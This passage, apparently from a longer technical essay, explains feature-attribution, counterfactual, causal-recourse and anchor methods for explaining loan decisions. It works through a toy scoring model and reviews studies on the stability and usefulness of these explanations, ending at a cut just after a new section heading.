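5. Pick a few features and fit a linear surrogate model to the outputs, so that the heavily weighted copies count most.

The last step is to look for the surrogate with the smallest weighted sum of squared errors, subject to a limit on the number of features. The surrogate's coefficients are the explanation.

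Ribeiro and colleagues showed why this can be useful, using a program that sorted messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It was 94% accurate on messages it was not trained on, but LIME revealed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism, a coincidence that would not hold in other data.

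LIME's results depend on the width of the neighbourhood as much as SHAP's depend on the reference case. In version 1, with income held at 40 and debt at 50, each extra month adds 5 points very near the applicant's 6 months. A line from month 6 to month 18 rises by 10 points a month because it crosses the point where the penalty ends. A line from month 6 to month 12 rises by 15 points a month, and one from month 6 to month 60 by only about 6. Each number is correct for its own range, and LIME has no rule for deciding which range is right.

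A very small neighbourhood does not reveal the penalty, because the penalty applies to everyone in it. Near the applicant, the slopes are 2 points for income, −2 for debt and 5 for months. Multiplied by the distances from P, they account for 150 of the 210 points, and the missing 60 are the penalty. Nair and colleagues make this objection to using LIME for refused loans, where the approved borrower may be far from the refused one. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that there may be no faithful linear surrogate if the model bends sharply near the case. They suggested measuring the surrogate's error on the sampled copies and showing it to the user.

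A small neighbourhood also causes a problem when a system returns only "approved" or "refused", because every altered copy may get the same answer. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021) adapts LIME for decision systems without training data. It draws each new value from a bell curve around the original, with a standard deviation of 1% of the value. For the applicant, that would usually move the score by a point or two, while approval is 110 points away, so every copy would be refused. The toolkit responds to one-sided samples by changing more features at once and doubling the number of copies, which helps people close to the threshold more than it helps this applicant.

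LIME's copies are random, so repeated runs on the same case can give different explanations.

Lundberg and Lee found that a LIME-style regression produces Shapley values if each combination of features gets the weight (*M* − 1) / [*C* × *k* × (*M* − *k*)], where *M* is the number of features, *k* is the number set to the applicant's values and *C* is the number of combinations of that size. They called this Kernel SHAP. With three features, the six mixtures of P and the applicant each get a weight of 1/3. The line must fit P's score of 660 and the applicant's 450 exactly, and come as close as it can to the other six scores. The best fit has coefficients of −20, −70 and −120. With many features, a program fits the line to a sample of the combinations.

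### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients is designed for neural networks. It uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input. The gradient at the case itself can mislead. If the output rises from 0 to 1 and then levels off, the gradient on the level part is zero, even though the input produced the entire rise. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore added up the gradients along the straight line from a reference case *x*′ to the case *x*. For a model *F*, this gives:

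share of *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ ] dα

The shares add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′) if the output has no jumps and has a gradient almost everywhere. Standard neural networks meet this condition. Usually 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough, so the method is practical for images with thousands of pixels.

Version 1 does not meet this requirement because its penalty is a jump. Away from the jump, its slopes are 2, −2 and 5, so the formula gives −20, −40 and −90 and again fails to account for 60 points. The method is no use for an ordinary decision tree because the tree's output is flat between jumps.

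If a very steep slope replaced the jump, integrated gradients would capture the penalty but divide it differently from Shapley. On the line from P to the applicant, debt reaches 40 halfway, when months are still at 15 and no penalty applies. The penalty appears two thirds of the way along, when months reach 12. Integrated gradients would therefore assign all 60 points to months, giving shares of about −20, −40 and −150. Sundararajan and colleagues found a similar difference with a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. When the inputs go from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, and Shapley gives half to each. They considered a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

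They also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its type that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Other researchers later found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proved uniqueness from other sets of axioms. These proofs do not establish which reference case a user should choose.

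### What an attribution states

On its own, "debt: −70" has no definite meaning. A complete statement for the applicant would be: "You scored 210 points below borrower P. When we replace P's values with yours one at a time and average over every order, your months since a missed payment account for 120 of those points, your debt for 70 and your income for 20." Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, which includes the output, the features, the reference case, the treatment of absent features and any sampling.

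A feature's share does not measure how much the score would change if that feature changed. Debt's share is 70 points, but if the applicant had P's debt of 30 and nothing else changed, her score would rise by 100, to 550. If she instead had P's 24 months and kept her own debt, it would rise by 150, to 600. Either change alone removes the whole penalty, while the attribution assigns half of it to each feature.

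An input's share also doesn't measure its full causal effect, because in the world a change in one input often changes others. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) criticises standard attributions for ignoring this. Suppose the applicant's income rises from 40 to 50 while she still owes 20, so her debt falls from 50% of her income to 40%. The higher income adds 20 points, the lower debt percentage adds another 20, and the penalty disappears, so her score rises by 100 to 550. The attribution gave income a share of only 20. Causal Shapley values include such indirect effects, but someone has to specify which features influence which.

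Even a causal account of the score would not explain why people repay loans. Version 1 gives 2 points per thousand of income whether or not income makes repayment more likely. Sudjianto and Burakov similarly distinguish what a feature contributes to a score from what it adds to the evidence about default. Suppose an applicant's payment history implies a 10% chance of default, and information about their use of revolving credit raises it to 20%, which multiplies the odds of default by 2.25. If the payment history already reflected the same problem, revolving credit use would add almost no evidence, yet the model might still deduct many points for it.

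An attribution also does not show the applicant how to get a different decision. Her largest share comes from a missed payment that she cannot undo, and the list does not show which changes are possible, how difficult they would be, or whether they would be enough. Cutting debt to 30, for example, would still leave her 10 points short. Geada and colleagues recommend LIME for showing what affected a decision and SHAP for showing by how much, but they use counterfactual explanations to tell people what they could do differently next time.

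## Finding what would change the decision and what would hold it in place

The applicant scored 450 and needed 560. A counterfactual explanation gives her a nearby set of feature values that would have closed this gap of 110 points. Version 1 has many such sets, including these four:

| Change | Income | Debt | Months | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Months only | 40 | 50 | 16 | 500 + 80 − 100 + 80 = 560 |
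| Debt only | 40 | 25 | 6 | 500 + 80 − 50 + 30 = 560 |
| Income only | 95 | 50 | 6 | 500 + 190 − 100 + 30 − 60 = 560 |
| Debt and months | 40 | 40 | 12 | 500 + 80 − 80 + 60 = 560 |

All four are correct, so a lender that wants to send her only one needs a rule for choosing it. Most methods pick the one closest to her current values.

### The search

Wachter and colleagues wrote the search as an optimisation problem. For a model *f*, a person *x* and a target score *y*′, the solution is the set of values *x*′ that solves:

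min over *x*′, max over λ: λ × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The first term penalises missing the target, and *d* is the distance between the person's real values and the altered ones. The number λ sets how much the target matters compared with the distance. Training a model uses the same kind of calculation, except that training adjusts the model to fit the data, while this search holds the model fixed and adjusts the data. A program carries it out in four steps:

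1. Pick random starting values for *x*′ and a small λ.
2. Adjust *x*′ until the sum is as small as possible.
3. If the score is still too far from the target, raise λ and repeat step 2 from the current *x*′.
4. Start again from other random values, since a search can get stuck, and keep the best result.

Suppose only months can change and *d* is the number of months added. With λ at 0.01, the sum is smallest at 14 months, where the score is 550. With λ at 0.1, it is smallest at 15.8 months, where the score is 559. As λ rises, the score approaches 560 but stays below it, so a program that accepts 559 as close enough would give advice that leads to a second refusal. The lender should run the final answer through version 1 and round it up to 16 months.

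Later researchers usually drop λ and look for the smallest distance at which the decision changes. They also use other search methods, such as integer programming and genetic algorithms, because following slopes does not work on models made of decision trees.

### Choosing the distance

Adding up raw changes would treat one month, one percentage point of debt and a thousand of income as equal. Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) before adding them up. Half of all borrowers are within one MAD of the median, so the MAD is larger for features that vary more between borrowers, and a change of a given size in those features adds less to the total.

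The result then depends on which borrowers the lender uses to measure the spread. Suppose one pool of past applicants has similar incomes, with MADs of 10 for income, 15 for debt and 5 for months. Another pool has widely varying incomes, with MADs of 50, 10 and 5. The table shows the distance for each of the four answers, measured in four ways, with the smallest in each column in bold.

| Answer | Sum of raw changes | Sum of scaled changes, similar incomes | Sum of scaled changes, varied incomes | Largest scaled change, similar incomes |
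| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Months 16 | **10** | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Debt 25 | 25 | **1.67** | 2.50 | 1.67 |
| Income 95 | 55 | 5.50 | **1.10** | 5.50 |
| Debt 40, months 12 | 16 | 1.87 | 2.20 | **1.20** |

Each answer is the closest under one of the distance measures, although the applicant and version 1 are the same in every case. Whoever picks the measure therefore decides whether she is told about her debt, her income or her payment record.

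The combined answer can never have the single smallest sum in the first three columns. It consists of 60% of the months-only change and 40% of the debt-only change, so its sum always falls between theirs. This is why Wachter and colleagues preferred a sum, which tends to produce explanations that change few features. Straight-line distance tends to spread the change across many features. In raw units, the nearest approved point by straight-line distance has an income of 43.0, debt of 47.0 and 13.6 months, so the applicant would have to change all three slightly.

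Wachter and colleagues saw similar effects in a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades. One student had a previous grade average of 2.7, an entrance exam score of 18.3 and a below-average prediction. The researchers searched for changes that would make the prediction average. When they used squared distance in raw units, the student needed a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4, and an exam score of 20.6. When they scaled each feature by its spread, the student needed a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1. When they used the sum of changes scaled by median absolute deviation, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

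People's own preferences often differ from these measures. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study in which 20 crowd-workers preferred the counterfactual selected by distance in only 63.81% of cases. The sample is tiny, but the result makes sense because a change that is easy for one borrower may be impossible for another.

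### Plausible, possible and varied answers

An unrestricted search can return impossible values. The law school data recorded race as 0 for white and 1 for Black, but the search first proposed values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues then ran the search with race fixed at 0 and again with it fixed at 1, and kept the closer result. For both Black students in their example, that result changed their race to white. This is useless as advice, but it shows that the prediction depended on race.

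A lender can also limit each feature to the range found in the training data, or accept only combinations of values close to those of many real borrowers. The income-only answer might fail the second, stricter test if hardly anyone with an income of 95 has debt of 50 and a recent missed payment.

A plausible answer may still require changes that the person cannot make. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, distinguish three kinds of feature: immutable features, such as race; features that change only as a result of something else, such as a credit score; and features that a person can act on directly, such as a bank balance. Earlier work had replaced the distance with a measure of how difficult the change would be for the person, and had excluded changes that the person could not make.

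Months since the last missed payment belongs to the second kind. It rises by one each month, and the applicant can't speed it up. "Months 16" therefore means waiting ten months without missing a payment, and the combined answer includes a six-month wait. If she needs the loan sooner, only the debt and income answers are left.

Since the lender doesn't know which change suits her, it could send several. Running the search from different starting values often produces several changes, but they may be nearly identical. DiCE, one of the methods in the AI Act ranking, searches for a set of changes at once. According to lecture slides from the Politecnico di Torino (2024), it extends the search of Wachter and colleagues to cover diversity and feasibility as well as closeness.

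Each added requirement needs a weight, and *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations* argues that these weights are hard to balance in advance. The method it proposes keeps the requirements separate and returns a set of answers with different trade-offs. None of the applicant's four answers beats another on all three of income, debt and months, so such a method could return all four. However, each answer would reveal a little more of the lender's formula.

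### Changing an input and acting in the world

The income-only answer is true of version 1 but misleading as advice. It raises income to 95 thousand while holding debt at 50% of income, so the applicant would have to increase what she owes from 20 thousand to 47.5 thousand. If she still owed 20 thousand, a raise would also lower her debt percentage and remove the penalty, as in the earlier example of a raise to 50 thousand. An income of 53 thousand would then be enough, with a score of 560.5.

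Her features also change over time. Suppose she repays one thousand a month, keeps her income at 40 and misses no payments. After five months her debt is 37.5% of her income and her last missed payment is 11 months old, which gives exactly 560. None of the four answers describes this route, though it may be the easiest.

Side effects can also work against her. If she cut her debt to 25 but missed another payment to do it, months would fall to 0 and she would score 530.

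Causal recourse takes these effects into account. Karimi and colleagues define it as the cheapest set of actions that a person can take so that, once the consequences have followed, the model gives the other decision. The two problems look similar when written side by side:

- Plain counterfactual: minimise *distance*(*x*, *x*′) so that *h*(*x*′) ≠ *h*(*x*)
- Causal recourse: minimise *cost*(*A*) so that *h*(*x*_A) ≠ *h*(*x*)

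Here *h* is the decision, *A* is a set of actions, and *x*_A is the person's features after those actions have taken effect. Calculating *x*_A requires a causal model, a set of equations for how each feature depends on the others. For a raise, the calculation has three steps:

1. Work out what the equations leave open about this person. Debt of 50% on an income of 40 means that she owes 20.
2. Apply the action by setting her income to 53.
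3. Recalculate whatever depends on it. Her debt becomes 20/53, or 37.7%.

In an example from Karimi and colleagues, a bank lends when salary plus five times the account balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 falls $25,000 short. The nearest counterfactual adds $5,000 to the balance. But if people save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to the balance, and together these are just enough. The raise moves the applicant further from their present position, but it takes about half as much effort by the researchers' measure.

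"Algorithmic Recourse: from Counterfactual Explanations to Interventions" proves that following a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to work only if the features the person changes have no effect on other features. The paper's alternative, causal recourse, takes those effects into account. The two methods were compared on German credit data, using 50 people whom a model had classed as risky. Plain counterfactuals required 39% more effort on average than causal recourse when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. For one 32-year-old man, the counterfactual meant waiting six years, while causal recourse advised him to wait one year and borrow $800 less.

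These savings partly reflect how the researchers set up the comparison. They estimated the causal equations from the same kind of data, chose the cost function, and used both to measure the two kinds of advice. They had also proved that, given the right causal model, their method's advice never has a higher cost under that function. The experiment does not show that real borrowers would save anything, because that depends on whether the equations are correct.

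Wachter and colleagues left out causal models because accurate ones are hard to build and to explain to the public. They added that treating features as independent makes sense when someone is checking a file for mistakes, since errors in different entries are often unrelated. That argument does not apply when a lender gives advice. The lender may not know how a raise affects most people's borrowing, but it knows that it divides by income to calculate its debt feature, so it can at least include relationships of that kind.

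When the effects of an action are uncertain, the definition of recourse has to change. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives a version in which the person must be approved with at least a chosen probability. Predicting the effect on one individual requires the full equations. With only a diagram of which features influence which, a lender can estimate average effects for similar people, which are less accurate. The paper also discusses improvement-focused recourse, which aims to make the person a better borrower and not just a higher-scoring one.

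### What one counterfactual proves

"With a debt of 25, you would have been approved" shows only that version 1 approves the combination of an income of 40, a debt of 25 and 6 months. People naturally infer more than that. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a 32-year-old who learns that she needs $14,000 in her account instead of $4,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year for two years. Her plan assumes that having more than $14,000 would also work and that being 34 by then makes no difference. The counterfactual guarantees neither, and with a complex model either assumption can be false.

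For version 1, the first assumption holds. Lower debt never reduces the score, so a debt of 20 would also have been enough. The second assumption holds if income rises but not if it falls. With debt at 25, an income of 41 would still be enough, but an income of 39 would score 558, which is below the threshold. Every counterfactual that lands exactly on the threshold can fail after a small change like this, and a lender could add a margin by aiming for 570 or 580.

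Günther and colleagues propose that the provider, not the applicant, should work out how far an explanation extends and state it on an "explanation card". Their sample card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises an applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. It also says that more savings would work, that housing doesn't matter, and that opening a checking account could undo the result, as might a change of job. For version 1, an equivalent card would say: "We would have approved anyone with an income of at least 40, debt of at most 25 and at least 6 months since a missed payment." A reader can confirm this from the formula, because every change in the stated direction either raises the score or leaves it unchanged. With a trained model, the provider has to analyse the model to find where such a statement holds.

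Even with a card, the applicant doesn't learn whether the refusal was correct or whether version 2 would approve her on the same terms.

### Anchors

An anchor, by contrast, is a rule made of a few conditions that keep the decision the same almost whatever the other features are. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the method in *Anchors* (2018), two years after LIME. A rule that fits the person is an anchor if its precision is high enough, usually at least 95%. Precision is the share of sampled cases matching the rule that get the same decision as the person. Coverage is the share of all sampled cases that match the rule.

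Both numbers depend on where the samples come from. Suppose the lender draws each feature independently, as follows:

- Income: 40 (50% of cases), 60 (30%), 80 (16%) or 100 (4%)
- Debt: 20 (40%), 30 (30%) or 50 (30%)
- Months: 6 or 24 (50% each)

The applicant's refusal then gives these results:

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No conditions | 21.9% | 100% |
| Months below 12 | 43.8% | 50% |
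| Debt above 40 | 48% | 30% |
| Income at most 40 and months below 12 | 60% | 25% |
| Debt above 40 and months below 12 | 96% | 15% |
| All three conditions | 100% | 7.5% |

The anchor is "debt above 40 and months below 12", because it has the highest coverage among the rules that reach 95%. Sampled cases that match it have debt of 50 and 6 months, so version 1 refuses them unless their income is at least 95. Only the 4% with an income of 100 meet that threshold. The anchor and the income-only counterfactual therefore describe the same boundary, but the anchor shows how rarely income alone outweighs the other two problems.

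With many features, a program cannot check every rule. The method of Ribeiro and colleagues starts with no conditions, adds one at a time, and keeps the ten most promising rules at each stage. It draws more samples for rules whose precision is close or uncertain, and accepts a rule only if its precision is high enough with 95% confidence. For each sample of tabular data, it fixes the features in the rule and copies the rest from a real row, which preserves the correlations among the copied features.

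If 20% of the sampled borrowers, rather than 4%, had an income of 100, the same rule's precision would drop to 80% and it would no longer be an anchor. Gaps in the sample can also hide errors. The rule "debt above 40 and months below 24" has the same 96% precision because the sample contains nobody between 6 and 24 months. Yet version 1 would approve a person with the applicant's income and debt whose last missed payment was 18 months ago. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, warns that anchors require someone to divide continuous features into ranges, which can create arbitrary thresholds.

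Anchors are least useful for people close to the boundary, where small changes reverse the decision. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, the model gave a man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000. His anchor needed nine conditions, including his country, race, age range and occupation, and would apply to hardly anyone else.

### How well people understand the explanations

Most experiments test whether people can predict a model's output or make better decisions with its help. They rarely test whether a refused person can act on the explanation and get approved, which is what matters most for recourse.

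Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME in a study of 26 students who were taking or had taken a machine learning course. The students saw explanations and then predicted the model's output for new cases, or answered "I don't know". On income data, after one explanation, students with anchors were right every time they answered, while students with LIME were right 68% of the time. But students with anchors answered 43% of the cases and students with LIME answered 89%, so LIME users gave more correct answers overall but also many wrong ones. After a second explanation, LIME users were also right slightly more often when they answered, at 90% to 87%. Anchors did better on most of the other tests, and their main benefit was that students knew when an explanation did not apply.

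In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to act as loan officers. Each participant decided on eight applications under one of six conditions: no AI, an AI prediction alone, or a prediction with similar cases, SHAP values, an anchor or three DiCE counterfactuals. The AI was right about five of the eight. Accuracy rose somewhat with SHAP (*p* = 0.035) and with counterfactuals (*p* = 0.015), but neither result met the threshold of 0.01 the researchers set in advance. Participants also found counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP. In their summary, the researchers credit counterfactuals with improving accuracy, but they base this on analyses they added after their planned tests.

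A range may be easier to use than a single point. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 236 people to receive no explanation, SHAP values, a single counterfactual or a counterfactual with a range for each feature. The participants estimated house prices with an AI prediction to help them. Only those who received ranges did significantly better than the group without explanations. The gains from SHAP (*p* = 0.16) and single counterfactuals (*p* = 0.08) could have been due to chance.

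Röber and colleagues overstate their results when they call ranges clearly superior, because the three types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. None of them helped people predict the AI's output for a new house. People who had seen ranges chose to rely on the AI more often, but the experiment did not vary the AI's accuracy, so the results can't show whether their trust was well placed or excessive.

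People can also prefer an explanation without learning more from it. In a study of 127 volunteers, Warren (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, found that counterfactuals helped people predict a simple system's decisions better than no explanation did, but no better than causal explanations. Yet people were more satisfied with the counterfactuals and trusted them more. An earlier experiment by Wang and Yin, described in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), found almost the reverse, with counterfactuals improving comprehension but not reliably raising confidence. Warren also found that people understood explanations about categories more easily than those about continuous quantities, and all three of version 1's features are quantities.

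## Testing an explanation before relying on it

People can be satisfied with an explanation that misdescribes the model, so someone has to check it against the model. A reviewer can repeat the calculation with new random seeds, change the case slightly, replace features to see how the score changes, and then try another method. The explanation tested here is the applicant's attribution against borrower P, which gives −20 points for income, −70 for debt and −120 for months.

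### New random seeds

Version 1's attribution requires only eight scores, so a program can calculate them all and get the same result every time. With many features, the program has to sample the orders in which it changes them, and the seed determines which orders it tries. Suppose it tried only three random orders. When months change before debt, the penalty falls on debt, which gets −100, while months get −90. In the other orders, debt gets −40 and months −150. In one run in eight, all three orders would be of the first kind, and debt would appear to be the main reason. With ten orders, this would happen in fewer than one run in a thousand.

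The seed often determines which borrowers are used for comparison too. Suppose half the lender's approved borrowers are like P and half are like Q. If the program draws two at random, both will be like Q in a quarter of runs, and in those runs income will replace debt as the second reason for the refusal.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured this effect on real data, using 100 comparison records per run and five runs per case. In one example from German credit data, a model refused a loan with high confidence. The first run gave the amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three reasons, while the next gave savings, checking account and credit history. On the larger Give Me Some Credit dataset, pairs of runs disagreed about the most important feature 42.9% of the time for one type of neural network. For the same type of network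 on the German data, the top feature stayed the same in about 96% of runs.

The straight-line distance between two sets of shares, a common summary measure, barely reflected these changes, because a small shift can reorder features whose shares are close. A reviewer should therefore check whether the stated reasons change across repeated runs. Hwang and colleagues explained 9,000 cases in about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per case, so five runs for a single applicant would take under a minute.

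An explanation can pass this test and still be wrong. One shortcut replaces the sampled records with a few typical ones, which makes reruns agree much more closely. But on Give Me Some Credit, the top three in 78% to 90% of the resulting explanations differed from the full-data version by more than the researchers' benchmark. Averaging P and Q into one borrower was the same mistake on a smaller scale.

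Reviewers sometimes change the training seed as well. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) did this on one dataset and found that a few of the retrained deep networks reversed the direction of an effect, while boosted trees gave a consistent explanation. Comparing retrained models helps reviewers judge a training process, but it doesn't show that the explanation of the applicant's refusal is wrong, because only one of those models refused her.

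### A slightly different case

Another applicant has an income of 39, debt of 40 and a missed payment 11 months ago. The score is 553, and a month later it is 558. Both scores lead to a refusal. The table shows the attributions before and after.

| Reference case | Months since missed payment | Score | Income's share | Debt's share | Months' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q | 11 | 553 | −42 | +40 | −45 |
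| Q | 12 | 558 | −42 | +10 | −10 |
| P | 11 | 553 | −22 | −20 | −65 |
| P | 12 | 558 | −22 | −20 | −60 |

When the applicant is compared with Q, the missed payment goes from the main reason to a minor one, although the score has moved by only 5 points. This happens because the comparison combines Q's debt of 45 with the applicant's 11 months. Nobody has this combination, and it incurs the penalty even though neither Q nor the applicant does. The penalty disappears at 12 months. P's debt is too low for any such combination to incur it.

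A large change in an explanation can be correct. If this applicant's debt had been 41 instead of 40 in the first month, the penalty would have applied and the score would have been 62 points lower, so the explanation should be different too. A reviewer should worry when the explanation changes much more than the score does.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that this kind of instability can't be corrected, because it comes from approximating a complex function with a simpler one, and that an explanation that varies arbitrarily between similar cases is worse than none. The first claim is too general, since the instability here came from choosing Q, and choosing P removes it. It is more convincing for LIME, which does fit a simpler model. Maratea and Ferone (2021), in *Pitfalls of Local Explainability in Complex Black-Box Models*, point out that LIME is least reliable near the boundary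 between two outcomes, where people are most likely to want an explanation.

### Replacing features

If an attribution correctly identifies the features that matter, replacing their values should change the score. To test this, the reviewer replaces the applicant's value with P's for one feature at a time and leaves the other features unchanged.

| Feature replaced | New score | Gain | Share of the gap in the attribution |
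| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Months (6 to 24) | 600 | 150 | 120 |
| Debt (50 to 30) | 550 | 100 | 70 |
| Income (40 to 50) | 470 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | | 270 | 210 |

The gains add up to 270, which is 60 more than the true gap of 210, because the test counts the 60-point penalty twice, once for months and once for debt. A reviewer who expected each gain to equal the feature's share would reject a correct attribution.

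The order of the reasons is a better check, and here it matches, with months first, then debt, then income. An explanation that named income as the main reason would fail this check, because P's income raises the score by only 20 points.

Replacing the features cumulatively avoids the double counting. Replacing them from most to least important raises the score from 450 to 600, then 640, then 660. The reverse order raises it to 470, then 570, then 660. Both orders add 210 points, but the first adds 150 of them in one step, as a good ranking should.

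One-at-a-time replacement can also miss an effect completely. Suppose the lender applied the penalty to anyone who had either debt above 40 or a missed payment in the past 12 months. If an applicant had both, replacing either one alone would leave the penalty in place, so neither would appear to have an effect. A reviewer who suspects an interaction should also replace features in pairs.

### Another method

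The last test is to explain the same decision with a second method. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often seen methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs, and hardly at all about the exact values. The paper defines six measures based on these concerns, such as the proportion of top features that two explanations share.

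They then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets. Two were tabular, covering 4,937 criminal defendants and 1,000 German loan applicants. For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some people. Disagreement was generally worse on the credit data, which has more features. On news articles, most pairs placed fewer than 10% of the top words at the same rank. Random seeds are unlikely to explain much of the disagreement, because they took enough samples for each method to give stable results.

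Some of this disagreement probably arises because the methods measure different things. Near the applicant's values, version 1 adds 2 points per thousand of income, so a method that reports slopes gives income a positive sign. SHAP gives it −20 because she earns less than P. Both are correct, but the study's sign measure would count them as disagreeing. The study's results fit this explanation. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over nearby points, and both report slopes. Integrated gradients agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input. The two pairs agreed poorly with each other.

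Before treating a disagreement between two methods as a warning, a reviewer should make sure that both explain the same output, use the same reference case and have drawn enough samples. Any remaining disagreement may come from how the methods are defined. For example, SHAP and integrated gradients divide a joint penalty differently. Querying the model cannot resolve such a difference. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which method is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

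Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people, most of whom had used these methods in their work, pairs of explanations of the same prediction. When participants saw a disagreement, they tended to favour SHAP. About a third of their reasons were general, such as a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition. Intuition is a poor guide because a surprising explanation may be the one that reveals a fault, as LIME's did for the program that relied on the word "Posting". Only 14 participants said they had met such disagreements in their own work, and the paper reports that 86% of them either used arbitrary rules of thumb to resolve the disagreements or did not know how to.

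Agreement between explanation methods is weak evidence too, because a developer can train the model to produce it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way to adjust the level of agreement during training.

More recent work keeps the method fixed and varies the model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different types of model that made the same predictions and found that their attributions differed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related limit, with the proof checked by computer in Lean. Suppose two features are closely correlated, and equally accurate models differ on which of them matters more. Then no ranking can match every model, stay the same across all of them and put the two features in order. This limit matters more to a lender choosing among candidate models than to the applicant, whose explanation has to match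 only version 1.

### The impossibility theorem

An attribution can pass all these tests and still not answer the question a person has in mind. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for methods with two properties, which SHAP and integrated gradients both have:

- Complete: the shares add up to the whole gap from the reference data's average output, as in Shapley's efficiency axiom.
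- Linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's share is what it would be if its function were the whole model.

Two invented models that use only income show the problem. Both give 480 points at the applicant's income of 40 and 500 at P's income of 50. In model A, the score rises by 2 points per thousand throughout. In model B, it falls by 2 points per thousand between 38 and 42, reaching 476, and then climbs by 3 points per thousand to 500. A complete method has to give income a share of −20 in both. A small raise would increase the applicant's score under model A and lower it under model B, and she cannot tell from the attribution which model she faces.

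The theorem makes this general. Suppose a user has a rule for deciding, from an attribution, whether the score rises or falls with income near 40. Let *a* be the probability that the rule answers "rises" when that is true, and *b* the probability that it answers "falls" when that is true, each for the least favourable model. Then:

*a* + *b* ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives *a* = *b* = 0.5, so no rule beats guessing in this worst case. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours near the person, such as "income matters" and "income makes no difference". The proof builds models like A and B, showing that for any behaviour near the person and any share, there is a model that has both.

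This requires two assumptions. Some of the reference data must lie outside the neighbourhood, as P's income of 50 lies outside the range from 38 to 42. The set of possible models must also be flexible enough to behave in any specified way inside the neighbourhood and differently outside it. Reasonably large neural networks meet that condition, but formulas with a fixed slope for income do not.

A worst-case result doesn't show how often the problem arises in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether attributions could identify which features the output was sensitive to and predict whether raising a feature would raise the output. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods such as gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data.

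The experiment on raising a feature was unnecessarily harsh because it treated a large positive share as a sign that a higher value would help. That rule would fail for the applicant even if version 1 were purely linear. Her income has a negative share because she earns less than P, yet earning more would raise her score. Integrated gradients generally did better when the reference was the lowest value of every feature, which fits this explanation because everyone is then on the same side of the reference. The test would have been fairer if each share had been divided by the difference between the person's value and the reference value. This does not affect the theorem, which covers every way of reading an attribution.

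The theorem does not apply to several questions. If the model is linear, dividing a feature's share by its distance gives the exact slope. For income, −20 divided by −10 is 2 points per thousand. For any smooth model, the gradient gives how a tiny change in an input affects the score. The theorem also does not affect SHAP's intended use, which is to divide the gap between two scores under stated rules.

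For a larger change, the reliable approach is to query the model at the values of interest. Checking a single value takes one query, but checking a range of combinations takes many more. In an example from Bilodeau and colleagues, a 90% chance of detecting a model's response to small changes in ten features requires about 20,000 queries, even with a known limit on how steeply the output can change.

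Limits of this kind can make other explanations useful as well. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it narrows down how the model might treat other cases more than the prediction alone does. The paper proves that counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, and that SHAP values and anchors are uninformative if it could be any decision tree. All three become informative when the possible models are simple enough, such as trees of limited depth.

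An applicant who knows only that she would score 560 with an income of 95 thousand can't infer anything about her score at 100 thousand unless she also knows something about how the model behaves. If the lender guarantees that each thousand of income changes the score by at most 2 points, her score at 100 thousand must be between 550 and 570. A lender can therefore make an explanation more useful by adding a true statement about how the model behaves for similar inputs, as the explanation card for version 1 does.

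### When the lender prefers a harmless answer

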